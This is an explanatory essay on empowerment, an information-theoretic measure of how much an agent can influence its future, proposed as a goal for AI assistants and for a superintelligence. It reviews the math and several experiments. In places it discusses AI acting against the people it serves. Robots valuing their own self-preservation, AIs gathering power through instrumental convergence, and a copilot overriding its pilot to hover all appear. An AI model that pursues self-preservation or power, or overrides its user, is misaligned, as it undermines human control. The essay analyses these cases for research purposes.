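# Maximizing Empowerment for All Agents as the Goal of a Superintelligent System

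## What empowerment measures and what maximizing it would mean

Empowerment is an information-theoretic quantity that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including bacteria, robots and people. Researchers first used empowerment to give simulated creatures and robots something to do when they had no task. Some now propose it as a goal for AI systems that work among people. Such a system would protect and widen the range of things people can bring about, rather than learn what they want. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human at almost everything, should maximize the empowerment of all agents. This goal is sensible only if "everyone's empowerment" is a well-defined quantity and a very capable system that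 maximized it would respect people's preferences, wellbeing and consent.

### Intrinsic motivation and the origin of the idea

Engineers usually give artificial agents their goals. They may write a utility function, which scores situations as better or worse. In reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by trial and error, they set up a reward signal, and the agent learns whatever behavior gets the most reward. Intrinsic motivation, by contrast, is a drive that an agent can compute from its own relation to its world, without an external task or reward. The term comes from psychology, where Ryan and Deci defined it in 2000 as doing something for the satisfaction in the activity rather than for a separate result.

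Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they objected that designers had to build and tune a new utility function for every new system, and they wanted one function that would suit any creature. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, gives the biological motive. Natural selection works largely through death, which is too rare and too late a signal to prepare an animal for every situation, so an animal would benefit from a drive that guides it from moment to moment. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and having more of these lets each of them do more in the future. Othello players had found a similar rule, called "mobility", which is to prefer positions that leave more moves, other things being equal.

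*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), the standard introduction to the subject, starts with an everyday example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they decide this without simulating their whole lives with and without one. Being prepared seems good in itself, or at least a good stand-in for whatever will matter later. This leads to the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, though Salge and colleagues note that the work so far does not establish it.

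Empowerment differs from curiosity, the best-known intrinsic motivation. A curious agent seeks to learn, so it has no reason to stay in a place it fully understands. An agent that maximizes empowerment will stay where it can do a lot, however much or little it knows about the place.

### The definition, with three small cases

The definition of empowerment uses three quantities that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. A fair coin has 1 bit of it before the toss, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outcomes x. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains after learning A. In communication,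 the mutual information between the signal sent and the signal received depends on both the line and how often the sender uses each signal. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information the sender can get by choosing those frequencies, so it depends only on the line.

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as the line. The agent sends by acting, and some steps later it receives, through its own sensors, whatever its actions have done. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For an agent in situation s,

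E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state the agent perceives at the end of it, and p(a) is a distribution over the possible sequences. Since I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), a high score takes variety in the reachable states together with reliability in reaching them. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) reads the two terms in the same way.

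An agent is in a room with four doors, each leading to a different place. If it picks each door a quarter of the time, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up, and knowing which door it took removes all of that uncertainty. Its empowerment is 2 bits, because no way of choosing among the doors can create more than 2 bits of uncertainty about four outcomes.

If all four doors instead open onto the same corridor, there is no uncertainty about the result to begin with, so the empowerment is 0. The same is true of an agent with a hundred moves that all lead to the same perception, because it can't control anything it can notice.

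The last case adds noise. The agent chooses between left and right, gets what it chose nine times in ten, and gets the opposite otherwise. If it chooses each equally often, the initial uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A failure rate of one in ten therefore reduces the score by nearly half. The score would also be 0.53 if the agent got the opposite of its choice nine times in ten, because the formula measures only whether different actions have distinguishable results, not whether the agent likes or intended those results.

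Without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or step in four directions, n steps can take it to 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which gives 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. With noise, counting states is not enough, and the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence equal weight, shifts weight toward the sequences whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the score stops changing. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. Five possible moves make 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten, so nearly every large application uses an approximation.

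### Having an option without using it

The maximum in the formula ranges over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates this with a cliff. An agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump, because the jump adds a reachable future. It will not jump if it would break at the bottom or face a long climb back, because either would leave it with poor options. To behave this way, the agent needs an accurate model of what stepping off the edge would do. If the ground is slippery, it keeps a little distance from the edge because it might fall by accident.

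So two different distributions over actions are in play. One is the hypothetical distribution that achieves the maximum, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, call the probing distribution and which never generates behavior. The other describes what the agent goes on to do. The usual maximizer works as follows:

- It lists the actions open to it now and predicts the state each would lead to.
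- It computes the empowerment of each of those states, taking the average where an action could lead to several.
- It performs the action with the best score, and starts again from wherever it lands.

A more ambitious version finds the reachable state with the highest empowerment and plans a route to it. Both versions assign each state an empowerment value, and the agent moves toward higher values. It will not seek out a state that people want it in if that state has low empowerment, a limitation that Salge and colleagues explicitly acknowledge.

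The phrase "maximizing empowerment" is slightly imprecise, since empowerment is already a maximum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point but still uses the phrase for two things that training can do: bring behavior closer to the capacity of the present state, and steer toward states where the capacity is high. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an agent can also raise its empowerment by altering its own sensors and actuators, and most of their early experiments on the evolution of sensors rely on this. An AI could likewise raise a person's empowerment by changing either the world around her or the person herself.

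### Effective empowerment

Because the true maximum is so hard to compute, recent work on assistants often drops it and uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the behavior the agent actually follows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced the name for the case of a person and an AI acting side by side. Its measure adds up, over time, the mutual information between the person's current action and a state some steps later, given how both parties actually behave. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls the same idea "on-policy empowerment" (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions).

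Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ greatly. Suppose a woman in the room with four doors takes the north door seven days in ten and each of the others one day in ten. Her empowerment is 2 bits and her effective empowerment is about 1.36. If she always takes the north door, her effective empowerment is 0, although she could still take any of the others. Effective empowerment can never exceed the entropy of the person's actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this bound to decide what an assistant should write. A language model estimates how predictable a person's next stretch of text is. Where the text is easy to predict, the person gains little effective empowerment by writing it, so the assistant may as well write it.

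Myers and colleagues give two arguments for switching to effective empowerment. First, one can estimate it from a record of what people do, without imagining stronger behavior that nobody has displayed. Second, it focuses on the part of the world that a person has some use for, whereas the original measure counts access to places she would never visit just as much. The first argument seems to me decisive for engineering purposes, but the second seems only half right, because the score now depends on how she behaves. A person with settled habits scores low because of those habits, and an assistant could raise her score by getting her to vary what she does, without giving her any new options.

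### What the analyst has to fix

Someone has to make several choices before empowerment can be calculated, and those choices can reverse the ranking of two situations. Its reputation for needing almost no settings is fair when it is compared with a hand-written utility function.

Measuring empowerment first requires choosing a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead at which the effects of actions count. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. With a horizon of one step, only the adjacent walls matter, and an agent locked in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. With five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells), and the central, well-connected cells score highest. Salge and colleagues consider a horizon of a hundred steps. If the agent can get from any cell to any other in that time,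 every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. They call this the tragedy of the Greek gods, because an agent that can do everything from everywhere gets no guidance from the measure. Too short a horizon misses the later benefits of restrictions. Salge and Polani give the example of environmental law, which restricts what people may do now in order to limit long-term damage.

A horizon ignores everything after a fixed step, while *discounting* reduces the weight of later effects gradually. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, an effect k steps away has γᵏ times the weight of an effect now. At γ = 0.9, an effect ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight and an effect fifty steps away about half of one percent. In Myers and colleagues' definition, γ sets both how far ahead the later state tends to lie (about ten steps on average at 0.9, about a hundred at 0.99) and how much a person's influence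 tomorrow counts relative to her influence today. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses separate discount factors, one for goals that a person attains late and another for the power she will have at later times. For a system that plans over decades, the choice of discount factor would affect how much weight the system gives to future people's control.

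Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the open grid. When the agent perceives only its own position, its five-step score is 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also perceives the box, its score near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because paths that end in the same cell but leave the box in different places now count as different outcomes. The agent's physical abilities are the same in both cases. So when an AI computes a person's empowerment, whoever specifies her sensors is deciding which of her abilities the AI will protect.

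Many later authors measure influence on the state of the world instead of on perceptions. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) gives a good reason for this. Under the perception-based measure, an agent at a text terminal could come close to the maximum by finding a command that echoes whatever it types, and an agent in a three-dimensional world could do so by buying a mirror. Influence over the world's state is harder to fake, but the analyst must still decide how finely to divide that state and which differences to count.

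Empowerment also depends on what an agent knows. If a switch's "up" position turns a lamp on during half of all days and off during the other half, someone who cannot tell which kind of day it is has 0 bits of empowerment over the lamp, and someone who can tell has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state that, in general, knowing more about the situation never lowers average empowerment and often raises it. Telling people things can thus empower them, at least when the information bears on what their actions do.

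The *action set* is easy to define in a grid world with five moves, but much harder to define for people. Cannell points out that anyone could type certain strings of characters today that would hand over billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive count of possible outputs puts that fortune within everybody's reach, though nobody can work out what to type. A usable action set has to be limited to what an agent could feasibly think of and carry out, which requires a model of the agent's mind. A smaller choice is whether the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance or can react along the way. Most published calculations assume a fixed sequence, which is simpler but tends to understate control.

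Finally, an agent's empowerment score depends on how it models other agents, because their actions change the results of its own. Salge and Polani describe a video game in which a computer-controlled companion maximizes its empowerment next to a human player who could shoot it. When the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, it kept out of the line of fire and tended to avoid the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues, who built the game, then kept the game and the objective the same but changed the model to rule out any player action that killed the companion. The companion became less inclined to flee.

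### Whose empowerment?

The formula applies to any agent and doesn't specify whose empowerment an AI should increase. Three objectives have similar names in the literature, and people arguing about one often end up arguing about another. The example of a robot that finds the only key to a storeroom shows how they differ.

A robot that maximizes *its own empowerment* keeps the key. Empowerment research began with agents of this kind. Salge and Polani recommend the objective, in moderation, as a source of self-preservation, because a broken machine can do nothing and so has zero empowerment. Cannell regards an AI driven purely by this objective as the standard example of a dangerous AI, one that is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them.

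A robot that maximizes *one person's empowerment* gives her the key. The robot chooses its own actions, but its score depends on the channel between her actions and her later perceptions. Researchers in this field call her the user and the robot her assistant. Salge and Polani based their substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics on this version, which they combined with the robot's own empowerment and the person's influence over the robot.

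Making *everybody's empowerment* the objective requires deciding who counts as "everybody" and choosing an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many individual scores into one number. The simplest rule is to add the scores, which gives an objective known as joint empowerment. Suppose one arrangement gives two people 3 bits each and another gives one of them 7 bits and the other none. The second arrangement ranks higher if the scores are added, 7 to 6, but the first ranks higher if only the worst-off person's score counts. Shannon's theory provides no reason to choose either rule, and Heitzig and Potham count the lack of any account of aggregation among the gaps in the earlier empowerment literature. Control over a shared thing is also limited, so one person's gain may be another's loss.

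The thesis of *instrumental convergence* links these objectives to the wider debate about advanced AI. It holds that agents with very different final goals benefit from the same means. Most goals are harder to achieve if the agent has been switched off, and money, information and freedom of action help with almost any goal. The entry *Instrumental convergence thesis* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, gives self-preservation, goal preservation and the acquisition of resources as the usual examples. Cannell credits Omohundro with an early version for AI in 2008 and finds the same idea in work by Klyubin and colleagues from 2005. Empowerment is a natural candidate for measuring what these means have in common. The thesis gives a reason to fear AI systems that seek empowerment for themselves, since many goals would lead them to do so. It also gives a reason to think that empowering people would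 help them pursue whatever they want.

The main rival to empowerment as a basis for assistance is *goal inference*, in which the AI watches what a person does, estimates what she wants, and acts on the estimate. Researchers usually do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward that would best explain the person's behavior. Goal inference can fail when people act clumsily or change their minds, or when the true goal is not among those the AI considers. Du and colleagues contrast the two approaches with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. The robot that infers goals guesses B and opens only that door, which leaves her stuck. The robot that considers her empowerment opens both B and C because they lead to different places, without ever learning where she wants to go. It leaves A closed because that door is too small for her, and D closed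 because it leads to the same place as C.

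## Assistants built to raise one person's empowerment

Researchers have built working assistants on the principle illustrated by the robot with the four doors, and have measured how much they help. These range from simulated robots in a two-dimensional room (2016) to a language model that suggests code to programmers (2025). Each project needed a way to estimate a person's empowerment with little computation, and most of the estimates depart from the original definition in ways that affect the results.

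### Three empowerments in place of Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Salge and Polani doubted that engineers could program such laws as written. Lawyers still argue over what counts as harm, and a robot whose sensors are unlike ours has even less to go on. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* they proposed three quantities instead, which a robot could compute from a model of how actions change the world, without understanding any language:

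- *Human empowerment* stands in for the First Law. Injury, confinement and obstruction all reduce what a person can do, so a robot that keeps this score high has a reason to prevent them.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* stands in for the Second. It is the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's later perceptions, and it is high when her behavior makes a reliable difference to the robot.
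- *Robot empowerment* stands in for the Third, because a destroyed robot has none.

In one simulation, Salge and Polani put a person and a robot in a room with a laser beam across it. The beam stops the person but does not harm the robot, whose body can block it. They computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. Her empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because she could then walk past, and low when the robot stood right next to her, in her way. It did not vary among positions too far away to affect her. Blocking the beam raised her empowerment only when she was close enough to cross. A robot that acts to increase her empowerment therefore clears her path when that helps her, without being given a rule about lasers or an estimate of where she wants to go.

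A second simulation shows how transfer empowerment works. The robot has a safety mechanism that switches it off whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around her at that distance, where a step forward or back determines whether the robot stops. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop in the same ring, because it loses whatever control over its position she gains. In another version, the robot copies her movements whenever it can see her, and transfer empowerment is high wherever the line of sight is clear. She could learn to steer the robot with gestures. This is the closest the proposal comes to obedience, but the resemblance is weak because any consistent response scores well, and a robot that always moved in the opposite direction would score equally well.

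Guckelsberger and colleagues gave their game companion a combination of these terms, with a horizon of two steps. When the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it would not follow the player through narrow corridors, where it would have had fewer moves. They fixed this by adding transfer empowerment, which they measured from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions. In another scene, two enemies threatened both characters. The companion escaped danger, then rescued the player, and then removed the threat to itself. The player had more health and could survive a hit, so this order was arguably best for the player too.

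That order was also wrong by Asimov's standards, and Salge and Polani used it to discuss how to weight the three terms. A strict ranking with human empowerment on top would make the other two terms irrelevant, because a robot can nearly always find some small gain in the top term. It would also have a robot let every robot on Earth be destroyed rather than scratch one person. A weighted sum avoids both problems, but the theory does not determine the weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would remove the weighting problem, since a robot that looked far ahead would protect itself and stay responsive for the person's sake, but they did not test this. If they are right, the robot may hurt the person a little today whenever it forecasts a larger gain for people later, and the outcome then depends on how accurate the forecast is.

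Salge and Polani treat these drives as secondary to the robot's job and say that the three terms are not a complete account of ethical behavior. The robot must be able to identify the human in its surroundings and know what she can do and perceive. Because the method can look only a short way ahead in practice, they think it suits situations where the robot could immediately obstruct or endanger someone, such as when she is about to fall into a pit. Like most empowerment calculations, theirs assumes fixed action sequences, although much of a helper's value lies in reacting.

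### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in 2020 and, to their knowledge, were the first to test it successfully with real users. They add a term to the reward that the assistant receives during training:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human. R_original covers things the assistant should do regardless of what the human wants, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment, and c_emp ≥ 0 is the weight on that estimate.

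In their first experiment, Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid who walks straight toward a goal but is trapped by heavy blocks, two if she starts in a corner and four if she starts in the center. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. It estimates her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The comparison assistants instead infer her goal from a list of either two candidates or every cell on the grid. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each setup and counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of steps in parentheses.

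| Assistant | Person starts in corner | Person starts in center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

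Goal inference works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. Otherwise it often fails in the center, always in the same way. The assistant puts a block on top of the true goal, and the person walks up to it and waits. The assistant learns nothing new from her waiting, so neither moves again. The empowerment assistant avoids this because a block beside her reduces the number of places she can reach. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that infers goals and switches to empowerment when the person gets stuck.

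The gap in speed is hard to judge from these numbers because the step counts leave out failed trials. The 2.27 steps for goal inference in the center cover only the half of the trials that it completed. The gap in success rates is probably due in part to the simulated person, since a real person would be unlikely to stand next to a block for a thousand steps without trying something else.

### The Lunar Lander study

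The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A trained copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. It passes the player's input through unless it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin.

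Counting reachable states makes little sense when positions vary continuously, and a full calculation of empowerment would have been too slow for training alongside a live player. Du and colleagues instead used a proxy that simulates ten random flights from each state and measures how widely their end points spread. In the grid experiment, the person still reached her goal in 99% to 100% of trials with a similar proxy, though she took more steps than with the direct estimate. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a wide spread indicates control only if random disturbances are about equally strong everywhere. In turbulence, for example, the end points would scatter even if the pilot had no control.

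Before recruiting people, the researchers tested the copilots with simulated pilots. One simulated pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed successfully in 11.6% of episodes when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot trained on the extra empowerment term. For another pilot, which tended to repeat its last action, the extra term made almost no difference (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

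Twenty people then played 25 practice rounds and 50 rounds with each copilot. The order of the copilots varied between participants, who did not know how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

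The empowerment copilot is meant to increase control, and it clearly improved landings, but its effect on how much control participants felt they had is uncertain. They rated it 4.7 for whether they had sufficient control, against 3.6 for the other copilot, but the difference is no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions asked. Their comments may explain the weaker result, since the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

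The copilot's performance depends heavily on the weight c_emp. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. Higher values made the copilot focus on stability. When the value was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the craft from landing. This makes sense because the score is higher for a hovering craft, which can still go in any direction, than for a landed one.

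The researchers could tell which weight on empowerment worked well because they knew the aim was to land, and the copilot's ordinary reward already included landing at the right site. The study is therefore evidence that empowerment is a useful addition to a task reward, but it gives no method for choosing the weight when nobody has told the assistant what the person is trying to do.

### Counting another agent's choices

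Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, dropped the task reward. They also wanted to avoid the simulator that Du and colleagues' method needs, and to let an assistant learn only by watching what happens. Their assistant helps another artificial agent, the leader, by maximizing the leader's *choice*, which they measure in three ways:

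- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could reach within n steps, counting every state that has any chance of occurring under its present behavior.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state n steps later. It gives less weight to states that the leader will hardly ever reach, and one can estimate it from samples.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads to a different state.

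The leader's effective empowerment over n steps is its entropic choice minus H(S′ | A, s), the part of the uncertainty that its actions do not explain. Without randomness, this term is zero and the two quantities are equal. With randomness, they can differ. For example, if a fair lottery decides which of four doors the leader goes through, the leader's entropic choice is 2 bits but its effective empowerment is 0. An assistant that maximized entropic choice could therefore succeed by making the leader's surroundings more random.

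Franzmeyer and colleagues did address the related problem that an assistant could raise the score just by moving around unpredictably, since the state of the environment includes the assistant's own position. They compute the entropy of the later state given the assistant's actions, which removes the variety the assistant contributes.

In one test, the leader can get an apple only by passing through a door that stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch elsewhere. The assistant never learns that the apple matters. In three kinds of environment, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that assistants trained to maximize the leader's choice did much better than other assistants trained without a reward, and in some cases better than assistants trained directly on the leader's reward. They also report cases in which maximizing choice made the assistant behave worse than it could have. The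 experiments show that training on choice can teach useful cooperation, but they provide little evidence about people because all the leaders were programs with fixed or trained behavior.

### Learning effective empowerment from behavior

By 2024 the main obstacle was scale, because random simulated trajectories that cover a small grid well cover a large environment poorly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced them with a learned estimate of effective empowerment, in a method Myers and colleagues call Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR).

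The method trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. The first receives the present situation and the actions of both the person and the assistant. The second receives the same input without the person's action, and the third receives a later state. During training, the program pairs each situation with the state that followed it and with states from other moments, and it adjusts the networks so that the real pairs match better than the false ones. After training, the match between the first and third outputs estimates how much more likely the later state is given both actions than it is in general. The match between the second and third outputs estimates the same thing without using the person's action.

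Subtracting one from the other leaves the contribution of her action:

log [ P(later state | situation, her action) / P(later state | situation) ]

Suppose a full pot of soup follows half the time after the person picks up an onion, and a quarter of the time on average. That action and outcome contribute log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. The average of such terms is the mutual information between her actions and later states. The assistant receives the estimated mutual information as its reward and learns by trial and error to create situations in which her actions make more difference.

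The paper also gives what Myers and colleagues believe is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and getting people what they want. Write E for the person's effective empowerment and J for the reward she gets, averaged over all the goals she might have. The theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Since J is at least (e/β)√E, high effective empowerment guarantees some minimum of average reward. The proof needs several assumptions:

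- The person chooses better actions more often, in a specific mathematical pattern known as Boltzmann rationality.
- Her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world.
- Given unlimited time, she could reach any state.
- The horizon is long enough, which means a discount factor close to 1.

The second assumption is the most questionable for a real person, whose goals cover a small and uneven part of what could happen. The guarantee is about an average over goals, so an assistant could meet it while serving most of the imagined goals well and the person's actual goal badly. The third assumption rules out permanent losses, which are among the things people would most want an assistant to prevent.

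Another, subtler problem is that as the horizon in the proof grows, her present action eventually stops having any direct effect on where she ends up. It still carries information about the distant future, but only because it reveals her goal, which shapes where she goes. At that limit, the quantity in the theorem has little to do with the causal influence that empowerment was meant to measure. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 by default, well short of the limit, so their results have to be judged without relying on the theorem.

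Myers and colleagues made Du and colleagues' grid harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, the older method eventually did as well as ESR and learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR scored much higher, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then ran tests in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

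| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, but the other methods were weak baselines. Random actions matched or beat reward inference in two of the kitchens and nearly matched it in the third. ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than random actions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and finishing that one might have been quicker.

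Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people. The assistant must observe the user's actions, which is easy in a game but often difficult elsewhere. Reversing the sign of the reward would train an assistant to minimize a person's influence, and the researchers warn that somebody could use this against political opponents.

### Language models that stop at the decision

In October 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, took the approach out of games and into programming. Coding assistants often write a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and repair. The method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the next real choice. It works as follows:

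- Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
- Ask a language model how likely each possible continuation of the real text is, given what comes before the cut. The model does not see the problem that the program solves.
- Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
- Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

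Empower relies only on the entropy bound, under which predictable text gives a person little effective empowerment, and doesn't compute anyone's empowerment. Unpredictable text can also give a person little empowerment. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name may be very hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does, and Empower would stop there just as it would before a choice of algorithm. The training also doesn't check whether the programmer has more influence after accepting a suggestion. However, nobody needs to rate the suggestions, and any collection of finished text can serve as training data.

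Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 4,138 competitive programming problems and tested them on 554 new ones. A larger language model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. With Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, the Empower assistants led to correct programs 17.0% to 17.8% of the time, and none of the alternatives exceeded 10.1%. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Empower again came first for every assistant, at 21.8% to 28.2%, but its smallest lead was two percentage points (21.8% against 19.8%), about the size of the standard error.

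The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained to write a fixed amount. In the paper's tables, improvements over such baselines range from about 31% to 191%, so the true average must be lower.

The human study had 18 participants. Each attempted one of two Python problems alone for 25 minutes, then worked on the same problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, an Empower assistant and the same model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The order of the assistants was random and hidden from both participants and researchers. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.56 against 12.91). Empower made fewer suggestions per person (about 208 against 333),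 and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants also tended to find its suggestions more relevant (61%), but in a group this small that could easily be chance.

These results suggest that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. They do not establish that empowerment is the reason, because the study did not test an assistant that was equally brief for some other reason. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations, about 6% by the paper's formula compared with 80%, and the researchers chose it because people in a pilot study preferred it. They reported preferences, acceptances and deletions, but not whether participants solved more problems. Ellis and colleagues also note that competitive programming differs from ordinary software work.

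### Horizon, number of people and known actions

As of that study, the approach has produced assistants that people can use and that they mostly preferred in two small experiments with 38 participants in total. In both experiments, the assistant was trained on a substitute for channel capacity, the original measure of empowerment. One used the spread of random flights, and the other used the predictability of text. The evidence that channel capacity itself is a good goal for an assistant comes from simulations.

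The planning horizons in this work are short, and they did not grow as the assistants became more sophisticated. The game companion looked two steps ahead, ESR looks about ten steps ahead on average, and Empower's mathematical justification concerns only the programmer's next action. None of these experiments could test what happens when an assistant restricts someone today for the sake of her options in ten years.

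Each assistant also had exactly one user, with no bystanders present whose control it could have reduced, so the scores could not have reflected harm to third parties. Myers and colleagues do note that their method could be applied to a single target or to everyone outside the assistant at once, and that designers must be careful about whom they empower.

Finally, the researchers knew in advance what the person could do. A Lunar Lander pilot has six combinations of thrusters, and a programmer in Ellis and colleagues' setup can accept, reject, type or finish. An assistant in someone's home or workplace would have no such list.

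## The argument that a superintelligence need only empower us

The assistants that researchers have built so far look only a few steps ahead. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, argues that empowerment becomes a better goal the further ahead an AI looks, which would make it best suited to a superintelligence. He applies instrumental convergence to people, arguing that an AI that secures the means we all need serves our goals without a detailed model of them. He also claims that an AI that seeks empowerment for people needs almost the same design as one that seeks it for itself.

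If the claim about means is right, a superintelligence would not need an accurate model of human values. Those values are complicated and change over time, so errors in an AI's model of them grow as it plans further ahead. Cannell expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change in the long run, and he thinks that building a mistaken version of them into a powerful AI could be disastrous. Health, knowledge, wealth and influence, by contrast, would be useful whatever people came to want.

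### Four possibilities

Cannell sets out the argument as a list of four statements, at least one of which, he says, must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on empowerment as a means.
2. A built-in drive that approximates empowerment is of no use to an advanced AI.
3. An advanced AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in maximizing other agents' empowerment instead of its own.

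He rejects the first three statements, which leaves the fourth. He finds convergence on empowerment intuitive and well supported, and adds that if agents did not converge, that would be good for safety in another way. If they do converge, a drive that approximates empowerment should be useful. And a capable AI will need a model of the world that includes itself and others.

He supports it with a sketch of the design. The AI predicts possible futures, finds a particular agent in each, estimates that agent's empowerment, and acts to bring about the futures with the highest estimates. The only difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is that the agent is the AI itself in the first case and a person or a group in the second.

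One commenter objected that all four statements could be false, since Cannell gives no argument that they cover every case. Suppose, for example, that an AI runs a chip factory and its designers reward it only for making chips. It gathers money and influence because they help it make chips, a drive to keep its options open speeds up its training, and it has good models of itself and its customers. The first three statements are then false. The fourth is also false, because it describes only AIs whose ultimate goal is already empowerment. Making this AI altruistic would mean replacing its goal of making chips, not just changing whose empowerment it maximizes.

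### Why the argument depends on patience

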